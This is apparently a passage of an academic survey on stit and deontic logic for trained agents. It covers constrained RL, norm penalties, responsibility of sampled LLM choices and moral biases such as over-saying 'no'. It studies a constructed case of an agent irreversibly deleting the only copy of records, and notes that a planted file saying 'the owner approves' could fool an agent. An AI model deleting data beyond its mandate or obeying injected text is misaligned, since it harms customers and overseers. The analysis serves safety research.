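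This is only a pilot study, with four participants. The tool's predictions correlated with the students' ratings at 0.77 over all formulas, but at only 0.16 among the optimised ones. So the tool could separate interesting obligations from dull ones but could hardly rank the interesting ones.

Two of the suggestions show how easily a designer could misread the results:

- ⊙[α cstit: ¬P≤0.6(F goal)] looks like a duty to reach the goal with a probability above 0.6. But P≤0.6 is about every policy, so its negation means only that some policy would reach the goal with a probability above 0.6. The agent can meet this duty and then walk off the cliff. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas themselves note that any first move meets it.
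- ⊙[α cstit: P≥0.6(F square 15)] looks less relevant to the task but is more informative. Square 15 is next to the start, on the side away from the cliff. A move in that direction succeeds 70% of the time, so the probability is at least 0.7 whatever the agent does later. The obligation shows that the best first move is away from the cliff.

The first problem disappears if we judge duties by the strategy, because the optimal policy then fixes the probability of reaching the goal.

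In 2024, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the work from determining an agent's obligations to changing a policy that conflicts with them. Their examples include a scenario with a drone and a playground, and 24 randomly generated gridworlds. They also checked obligations in a 50,000-state abstraction of cartpole, a standard control task in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. Checking models of this size is feasible because, once the policy is fixed, finding the probability of reaching a goal only requires solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. The cartpole result applies to the original controller only as far as the abstraction is accurate.

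### Maximising reward under a constraint

A designer may want the agent to meet an obligation that its reward does not produce. Makarova and Abbas give the example of a home care robot that earns more reward the faster it reminds a person to take their medication, helps them shower and makes breakfast. The person may expect breakfast after the shower and medication after breakfast (except on fasting days), and may want to linger over coffee. All this would be hard to express in a reward, so Makarova and Abbas impose it as a constraint instead.

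Their algorithm looks for the policy with the highest value among those that satisfy a PCTL formula such as P≥λ(φ U ψ) from the initial state:

1. Start with a policy that satisfies the formula.
2. For every state, calculate the probability that φ U ψ comes true if the agent follows the current policy from there.
3. At each state, keep only the actions after which this probability is still at least λ.
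4. Switch to the action with the highest value among these, if that improves the policy.
5. Repeat until nothing changes.

Their theorem states that the algorithm always ends with a policy that satisfies the formula and is locally optimal, meaning that no change of action at a single state would raise the policy's value without violating the formula. A better policy may still exist, but reaching it would require changing several actions together.

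The proof has a gap, however. The third step tests the probability from the state where the action changes, but the formula has to be true at the initial state. Suppose a robot must deliver medicine with probability at least 0.5. It first takes a lift, which breaks down half the time and leaves the robot stuck. After the lift, it can follow a corridor that always leads to the patient, or take a shortcut that leads there half the time but earns more reward. With the corridor, the overall probability of delivery is 0.5, so this policy satisfies the formula. Once the robot has left the lift, the shortcut gives a delivery probability of 0.5, so it passes the test and the algorithm switches to it. This lowers the overall probability to 0.25.

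This is easy to repair by recalculating the probability from the initial state before accepting a change. The rest of the proof then works, because there are finitely many policies and each accepted change improves the current one. Makarova and Abbas also check the final policy against the formula in their experiments, which would catch such a failure.

They ran the algorithm on two MDPs, with four and six states, small enough that they could find the best policy by trying every one. On the four-state MDP, the algorithm found the best policy for both formulas they tried. The six-state MDP represents a robot moving around a grid with a hazard. When the robot had to reach a particular state with probability at least 0.3, the algorithm stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, while the best one had a value of 78.71.

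To escape such local optima, Makarova and Abbas let the algorithm pick a random permitted action with probability ε, even if it makes the policy worse. They tested this on the same grid with a stricter formula, which requires that, with probability at least 0.85, the robot avoids the hazard until it reaches a goal. They ran the algorithm 100 times for each of several values of ε. At the best value, 0.4, it found the best policy in 42 of the 100 runs. With a small ε the algorithm tends to get stuck, and with a large one the policy may never settle. Given unlimited time, any positive ε would eventually lead to the best policy, but they concede that this is little more than brute force. The method is still far from practical use, since it misses the best policy in most runs even with only six states.

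### An optimal agent with a bad reward

In EAU, an agent ought to do whatever maximises its reward. Makarova and Abbas conclude that an agent meets its obligation if it acts optimally. So an optimal agent meets all its obligations even if the reward is bad.

Suppose a hospital rewards its care robot only for finishing its round quickly. When a patient's alarm sounds, continuing the round earns more reward than going to the bedside, so the robot ought to continue. If continuing guarantees the patient's death, the robot also ought to see to it that the patient dies. A perfectly trained robot would meet this obligation, and one that went to the bedside because it was badly trained would breach it.

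One reply is that EAU obligations describe the reward without endorsing it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that every choice of reward implicitly contains values, which the designer needs to see. Their example is a driverless car whose reward permits it to put others at risk to protect its own passengers. If this permission stays hidden, other drivers cannot interact with the car safely, and the designer cannot tell whether it was intended. In the hospital, "the robot ought to see to it that the patient dies" would be a useful warning. Their 2020 paper separates the system designer, who has to give the system the right obligations, from the control engineer, who has to make the system meet them.

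I see no problem with using this to debug a reward, but it does not establish which obligations are right.

 The designer has to bring a separate list of obligations to compare with the derived ones.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas read an obligation as something the agent is trying to bring about, but ⊙ does not distinguish an agent's aims from side effects. They note in their 2020 paper that if every history in the best choice also satisfies an unrelated condition, such as one on the motor's energy consumption, the car ought to see to that as well. Similarly, if the nurse robot's fastest route passes the kitchen, the robot ought to pass the kitchen, even though it is not rewarded for doing so.

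Makarova and Abbas answer the objection differently, by using two rewards. The explicit reward R represents the agent's mission, such as getting the chores done quickly. A second, implicit reward R_d (d for "deontic") represents the agent's obligation, which it meets by acting optimally according to R_d. The algorithm should then find the policy that does best by R among those that are optimal by R_d. The objection no longer applies because an agent can now be optimal for its mission and still breach its obligations.

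However, nobody has the reward function R_d. Makarova and Abbas have only the PCTL formula, and they suspect that rewards for individual states cannot always reproduce what such formulas require, because other researchers have proved a similar result for LTL. For example, suppose a robot can take one of three routes to a patient, which get it there in time with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. If it ought to arrive in time with probability at least 0.5, the second and third routes are both allowed.

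The second and third routes can both be optimal under R_d only if they have the same expected reward. They differ only in how often the robot arrives in time, so R_d must give the same reward for arriving in time as for arriving late. But then the first route, which the norm forbids, is also optimal. If R_d instead gives more reward for arriving in time, only the third route is optimal, and the robot may not take the second even if it is much better for the mission.

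We can solve this by assigning values to whole histories, with 1 for every history on which the robot takes the second or third route and 0 for the rest. But we first have to work out which routes satisfy the formula. Makarova and Abbas concede that this is circular, because the best histories are the ones with the highest utility, but we need a logical criterion for the best histories to assign the utilities. They acknowledge that this seems to make the second reward unnecessary, which conflicts with the basic idea in stit logic that obligations come from utilities.

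In practice, their algorithm uses only the formula, and their theorem does not need the stit operators. The designer stipulates the norm, much as a modeller stipulates the ideal histories for O_α. The designer can require behaviour that the mission's reward would never produce, but the logic no longer explains why the agent ought to behave that way.

Cignarale separates the two kinds of value similarly, ranking actions by expected moral value instead of the agent's personal utility. This also avoids the objection, as long as somebody can supply the moral values.

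### Norms as penalties

Most recent work on norms for trained agents starts from explicit norms rather than deriving them from a reward. For instance, *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) represents conditional norms directly and lets an agent's beliefs determine which apply. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states requirements in LTL and trains the agent on a constrained problem with a cost as well as a reward.

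In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) turn norms into penalties. They describe each way of violating a norm with an LTL formula over finite traces and subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever a violation occurs. They punish violations instead of rewarding compliance because an agent rewarded for compliance may prolong its task to collect more rewards.

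They tested this in the game Pac-Man, where the player eats food pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts for extra points. They trained neural networks with two common algorithms, DQN and PPO, and averaged each result over 20 trained agents that played 10,000 games each. Without norms, the agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game and scored about 1,490 points. A penalty for eating ghosts reduced these averages to less than 0.01 ghosts and about 850 points.

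In a harder test, the agent must not eat ghosts but must eat one before its score reaches 100. PPO agents missed the deadline in about 4% of games and ate about one ghost per game, which is the best compromise between the two norms. DQN agents missed the deadline in about 41% of games and won only 18% of all games. Neufeld and colleagues then added a contrary-to-duty obligation to give up a turn after eating a ghost, and the PPO agents almost always complied. EAU could not represent the first two norms as obligations that both hold, because obligations derived from a single ranking never conflict.

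The designer still has to choose the size of each penalty. An earlier method calculated penalties that enforce a strict order of priority among the norms, but Neufeld and colleagues point out that this can have absurd results. If avoiding collisions has absolute priority, a driverless car will never leave the garage, because any journey carries some risk. They instead try 100 combinations of penalties for each set of norms and select the one that scores best on a measure in which a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight loss on a major one.

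The bad-reward objection in its original form does not apply to this approach. If the penalties are too small, an agent can be optimal for its reward and still break a norm, but the LTL formula will record the violation. However, the formula depends only on the trace, so it records the same violation whether Pac-Man chases a ghost across the maze and eats it or eats one that wanders into him in a dead end.

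## Where a learned agent's choices, histories and values come from

Pac-Man can move in four directions, and the game's code determines what happens after each move. Many trained agents now work in settings where nobody has written such rules. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents built on large language models that send email, run shell commands and manage files, and sometimes take irreversible actions without recognising that a task is beyond them. To judge such an agent with a stit or game model, somebody has to supply its choices, the tree of histories and the values.

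No published work seems to apply stit logic to a language-model agent. The nearest work is Makarova and Abbas's translation of MDPs into stit models, which covers agents trained by reinforcement learning. The example below is therefore constructed.

### Three senses of "could have"

Suppose a company asks a language agent to free up space on a server. The agent finds a large folder that looks like an old backup but holds the only copy of a customer's records. It has three options:

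- **Delete** the folder, which destroys the records.
- **Ask** the folder's owner, who may say no or may approve the deletion by mistake.
- **Wait** and leave the folder alone, in which case the records survive.

In this situation the agent's policy assigns probability 0.97 to deleting the folder, 0.03 to asking and 0 to waiting. The agent deletes the folder. Whether it could have prevented the loss depends on what "could have" means. The phrase may mean that the environment allowed another action, that the policy gave another action a positive probability, or that the agent would have acted differently under other training or instructions.

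As before, an agent "could have prevented the loss" only if it had a choice under which the records survive on every history. The last column is based on dominance and the assumption that only the records matter.

| Options that count as choices | Choices | Could have prevented the loss | What the agent ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed by the environment | delete, ask, wait | true | wait |
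| Positive probability under the policy | delete, ask | false | ask |
| Taken as instructed, or if told to check with owners first | delete, ask | false | ask |
| Taken as instructed, or if told to change nothing | delete, wait | true | wait |

If only options with positive probability count, the agent's habits limit its duties, so an agent that never waits has no duty to wait. If it always deletes the records, deleting is its only choice and therefore optimal, so it ought to see to it that the records are destroyed. Actualists reason the same way about Professor Procrastinate when they exclude the option of writing the review because he will never take it.

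A probability of exactly 0 also rarely comes from the network itself. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet 2026) describes how language models produce text. At each step, a function called softmax gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, which is never exactly 0. To pick a token, greedy decoding takes the most probable one, top-k sampling draws from the k most probable, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold.

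Suppose each of our agent's options begins with a different token, and softmax gives "delete" 0.96, "ask" 0.03 and "wait" 0.01. With a threshold of 0.98, nucleus sampling keeps "delete" and "ask", which total 0.99, and rescales their probabilities to about 0.97 and 0.03. With a threshold of 0.95, only "delete" remains, and with no threshold, all three options do. The network is the same each time, so a setting that an operator can change in a configuration file determines whether the agent "could have" waited.

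A tester also cannot observe that a probability is 0. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) reports the answers of two OpenAI models to 1,000 requests each for advice on whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. None of GPT-4o's answers was yes, but its true probability of answering yes could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 30 in 10,000 requests. The other model, o1-mini, was trained differently, and 40.1% of its answers were yes.

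But if every change of instructions counts, nearly any agent could have done nearly anything. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers can change when the options are labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". It seems better to count only changes that would give the agent a reason to act differently, such as telling it that the folder holds the only copy. If the agent would then have waited, better information would have prevented the loss, but if it would have deleted the folder anyway, the designer has to change the agent.

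Mu and Najib combine the policy's probabilities with the alternatives the environment allows. They define responsibility both as a share and as a yes-or-no matter. For a single agent, the yes-or-no definition requires that the outcome come about on every history with positive probability under the agent's policy, and that some other policy could have led to a different outcome. Our agent does not meet the first requirement, because on one history it asks and the owner says no.

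The agent's share of responsibility is still large. If the owner wrongly approves half the time, the probability of loss is 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.985. Waiting would have reduced this to 0, so the agent's share is 0.985. A designer could therefore free an agent from yes-or-no responsibility by adding a tiny random chance of asking, even though this would barely protect the records.

### Whether a network has choices at all

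Treating each option with positive probability as a separate choice assumes that the random draw belongs to the agent, but chance can also divide histories in a tree of moments. If we attribute the draw to chance, deleting and asking belong to the same choice, so the agent never guaranteed the loss and is not actively responsible for it.

Keshet argues that sampling from a learned distribution is not choosing, because it involves no deliberation or commitment. On this view, free will depends on acting for reasons and owning one's actions, which language models cannot do. It does not depend on indeterminism. Keshet concludes that responsibility remains with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use the models.

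Greedy decoding raises the opposite worry, since the network then always gives the same output for the same input. Bentzen considers a sceptic's suggestion that some function might determine which available choice an agent makes, so that the agent is not free. Bentzen thinks freedom requires indeterminism, control and purpose, but replies that a formal model represents the assumption that agents are free and doesn't have to prove it. Bentzen accepts that the same models might represent artificial, determined agents equally well.

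For most purposes, the environment is the best source of choices. The tree represents what the server would have accepted, and the network selects from it, at random or not. "The agent saw to it that the records were destroyed" is then a statement about how the agent's choices divide the histories, and Keshet could accept it without blaming the agent.

The drawback is that an environment allows outcomes the agent doesn't know how to bring about. Suppose an encrypted second copy of the records exists. The server would have accepted the password if the agent had typed it, so the agent could have restored the records in the same causal sense that the robot with two buttons can open the door. The remedy is again to compare options across all the situations the agent cannot tell apart.

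### Tokens, tool calls and plans

A modeller also has to decide how large a single choice is. Suppose the command to delete the folder is four tokens long. If each token is a choice, only the last one guarantees the loss, because until then the agent could have completed the command differently. If a whole tool call (a complete command sent to another program) is a choice, sending the command guarantees the loss. If a plan is a choice, the agent may have guaranteed the loss much earlier, when it decided to clear the largest folders first, but only if nothing could have changed the plan afterwards.

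The tool call seems the most natural unit for this agent, because nothing on the server changes until a command runs. But tokens still matter, because the sampler works on them. Suppose the ways of avoiding deletion branch off at four successive tokens, with probability 0.01 at each, instead of all at the first token. Under softmax, the agent still deletes with probability 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. But with the threshold of 0.98, nucleus sampling now discards the alternative at every token, so the agent always deletes. Two networks that would delete equally often without a threshold can therefore have different options when one is applied.

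### What counts as doing nothing

A robot can keep still, but a language model always outputs something when it runs, even if only a message that ends its turn. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) define inaction in *OMIT the Action* by the "default trajectory", which is what would happen if the agent did nothing to change it. In their example, the agent has hit a deer with a car, and a friend knows how to put the injured animal down. Inaction leaves the deer to suffer if the friend is waiting for the agent's word, but leads to its quick death if the friend will go ahead unless stopped.

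A modeller can find a server's default by running a copy of it without the agent. If a scheduled job will delete the folder at midnight, the records will be lost by default, and an agent that waits allows the loss. The same test classifies the robot that stops sending signals to the ventilator as inactive, because the ventilator would also stop without the robot.

The result depends on when the test starts. Suppose the agent itself scheduled the midnight job an hour ago. Letting the job run is inaction if the test starts now, but the agent destroyed the records if the test covers the whole hour. The definition does not determine which starting moment is right.

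### Simulators and fitted models

The most reliable tree comes from a simulator whose rules the designer knows. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use such a simulator for a drone that carries biohazardous material across a city to a hospital. Like the agent in their cliff grid, the drone sometimes slips in an unintended direction. Because they set the probabilities, the tree is exact even for routes no drone has flown.

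For agents controlled by neural networks, they also use smaller MDPs fitted to data. A fitted model is least reliable where data are scarce, and a counterfactual question may be about exactly those cases. For example, 1,000 runs of the storage agent would produce about 970 deletions, 30 requests to the owner and no case of waiting. A model fitted to this log would have no data on what waiting leads to. The designer can collect that data by making the agent wait in a test copy of the server, which amounts to building part of a simulator.

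### World models recovered from the agent

A third possibility is to recover the tree from the agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the behaviour of a sufficiently capable agent reveals how its environment works. Their theorem assumes that:

- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other,
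- the agent observes the whole state and has a deterministic policy, which depends on the goal it receives,
- for every goal with at most n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences, the agent succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

For a transition with true probability P, it is then possible to calculate an estimate from the policy alone, with an error of at most

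√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method gives the agent goals that work like bets. Suppose we want to know how often a command succeeds. The goal is either to press the left key first and then have at most k of the next 20 attempts succeed, or to press the right key first and then have more than k succeed. The agent's choice of key shows which half of the goal it is pursuing. We repeat this with different values of k. If the true probability is 0.35, an optimal agent presses the right key for every k up to 6 and the left key from 7 onwards. The switch at 7 gives an estimate of 7/20, or 0.35.

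With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.07 for n = 101 and about 0.02 for n = 1,001. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the same δ and n = 101, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem without learning that a rare accident is possible, although safety analyses are often about rare accidents.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the third assumption, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The method cannot work for an agent that pursues only immediate results, because they prove that such an agent can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

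*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents whose choices may be random, provided δ is below ½. The bound is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two keys achieves at least half the best success rate, yet its behaviour reveals nothing. The paper also shows that, for deterministic agents, goals with only two alternative sequences are enough.

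Cifuentes's version holds even if the agent cannot tell any of the environment's states apart. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. After the first action, the agent can do no better than move at random, and it may achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the hidden states.

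For the storage agent, this approach would have one advantage over logs, because a goal can require the agent to wait even if it never waits under its usual instructions. But the theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, and once the agent deletes the only copy, no action brings the records back. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible losses, unless the designer tests the agent on a server that can be restored.

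A recovered model also leaves out things that a logic of obligation requires. The modeller has to supply the states, the actions and the goals. The transition probabilities do not determine which of two simultaneous changes caused the other, so they cannot replace the effect laws of a causal model. The method recovers the environment's true behaviour rather than the agent's beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that if we measure the agent's competence against its own model of the world, the same method returns that model. It would then be a natural basis for a subjective ought.

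### Hidden state, memory and other learners

The storage agent doesn't know that the folder is the only copy. If we build the tree from its observations, the moment with one copy and the moment with two become a single moment, where deleting destroys the records on some histories and not on others. The tree can still satisfy both standing conditions, no choice between undivided histories and independence of agents. But deleting no longer guarantees the loss, because the model treats a hidden fact as chance. To avoid this, we can keep the moments separate and represent the agent's ignorance with a knowledge operator.

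Memory is no problem if a moment includes the whole past, but it is a problem if we identify moments with states of the server, since the agent may treat the same server state differently after a different conversation. The condition of no choice between undivided histories also helps distinguish scheduling a deletion for tomorrow, which changes what will happen by default, from writing a note to delete the folder tomorrow. An agent that only writes itself the note has not yet made that choice, since it may ignore the note.

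Several agents can violate independence if their choices come from the policy. Suppose two copies of the storage agent have the same prompt and the same random seed. Each may delete or ask, but on no history does one delete while the other asks. If their choices come from the environment, independence holds, because the server would accept either command from either copy. (It fails again if only one of them can write to the disk at a time, as with the two robots at the narrow doorway.)

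If the other agents keep learning, the same action can have different results later. This violates Richens and colleagues' requirement that transition probabilities be fixed. The tree can still represent this, but only if each moment includes what every agent has learned so far.

### Letting a language model search for strategies

Language models have so far been more useful to these logics as tools than as subjects. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) use a language model to find strategies in NatATL, a version of ATL. A NatATL strategy is a short list of rules, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition is true. For example, a strategy could be "If there is no second copy, ask; otherwise, delete." A formula limits how complex the rules can be, and existing model checkers have to try an enormous number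 of combinations.

Aruta and colleagues give Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, a game structure and a goal, and it proposes a strategy. A conventional model checker then accepts or rejects the strategy, so the program never accepts one that fails. If the checker rejects a strategy, it may send back an explanation for the language model to use in another attempt.

They built a collection of 4,211 problems and report 92% accuracy on 1,411 of them. The language model proposed a strategy that failed in 41 cases. In another 72 it found no strategy, although ordinary ATL, which has no limit on complexity, indicated that one might exist. These figures exclude 51 cases in which the output was cut off, and counting those as failures would lower the accuracy to about 89%.

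The method handled structures with up to 50 states and groups of up to 11 agents in about 200 seconds, whereas an earlier tool ran out of time at 14 states. The comparison slightly favors the new method, because a strategy may still exist when the method fails to find one.

The method takes the game structure as input, so it does not help find a trained agent's choices or tree. Aruta and colleagues say that earlier work that used language models as agents and planners lacked a formal treatment of strategic interaction.

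### Where the values could come from

The training reward is the obvious source of values, but one objection is that an optimal agent with a bad reward would then meet all its obligations. For a language model, it is also often unclear which reward to use. As Keshet notes, the first stage of training rewards the model for predicting the next token of human text, and that reward does not rank the possible outcomes for a customer's records.

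Later stages of training usually use people's ratings. Developers can train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these ratings, and could in principle use it to score a written description of any history. But the scores can serve as values only if the same history gets the same score however it is described.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that chat models lacked such consistency. They compared models with 285 people on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger bias towards inaction (omission bias) than people did. A second study with 474 people found that most models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

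404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that four models chose to help others 99.25% of the time on average when helping required no action, but only about half the time when it required action. People chose to help about half the time in both cases. The gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the models.

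These biases probably come from the later stages of training. As Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases, but the version without that training and one trained on data from psychological experiments had neither. Maier concludes that people's ratings of responses are not enough to detect or avoid such problems. The study did not test reward models, but a reward model trained on the same kind of ratings could easily have the same biases.

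The deer example shows why omission bias matters for values. A model that answers "no" in both versions prefers the deer's suffering to its quick death in one version and the reverse in the other. No ranking of these two outcomes alone gives both answers, but a ranking that also counts the agent's own interventions as bad can, so omission bias need not be a mistake. Somebody who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it might refuse both to order the killing and to stop it. A tendency to say "no" cannot be justified this way, because rewording a question does not change who does what.

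Lee and colleagues' test cannot separate the two biases, since inaction is always the answer "no". They measured how often eight models chose inaction in both versions of 218 dilemmas:

| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion parameters) | 55% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) | 49% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5 (9 and 27 billion) | 27% | 17% |

The lowest rate was 6%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but this model chose action in both versions 23% of the time, which is just as inconsistent. The rates would be lower for typical dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected cases in which a language model playing five kinds of moral philosopher gave conflicting answers. The eight models averaged about 30% on these cases and 12% on the rejected ones. Asking models to state a moral principle before answering lowered the average rate, and asking them to argue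 against their first answer raised it.

Not all models tend towards inaction, either. When asked whether to pull a lever to divert a trolley, o1-mini answered yes 99.2% of the time. All the models in these studies are older or smaller than those companies now use as agents, so the exact rates may not apply to those agents.

A separately written norm doesn't depend on the model's answers. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reward their drone with 10 points at the hospital and subtract one point everywhere else. They also give it an explicit obligation to avoid a children's playground with a high probability, rather than subtracting more points for flying over it. They argue that balancing rewards becomes more arbitrary as the number of moral conflicts grows.

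The storage agent could have a rule against deleting a folder unless a second copy exists or the owner has agreed. A program can check this rule before each tool call, and nobody has to decide how much disk space a customer's records are worth. But the program needs reliable information about who the owner is and whether they agreed, and it can't rely on the agent for this. According to *Agents of Chaos*, current agents have no explicit model of whom they serve and whom their actions affect. They also receive both instructions and data as tokens, with no fundamental difference between the two. A file in the folder that reads "the owner approves" might therefore convince the agent that the owner has agreed.
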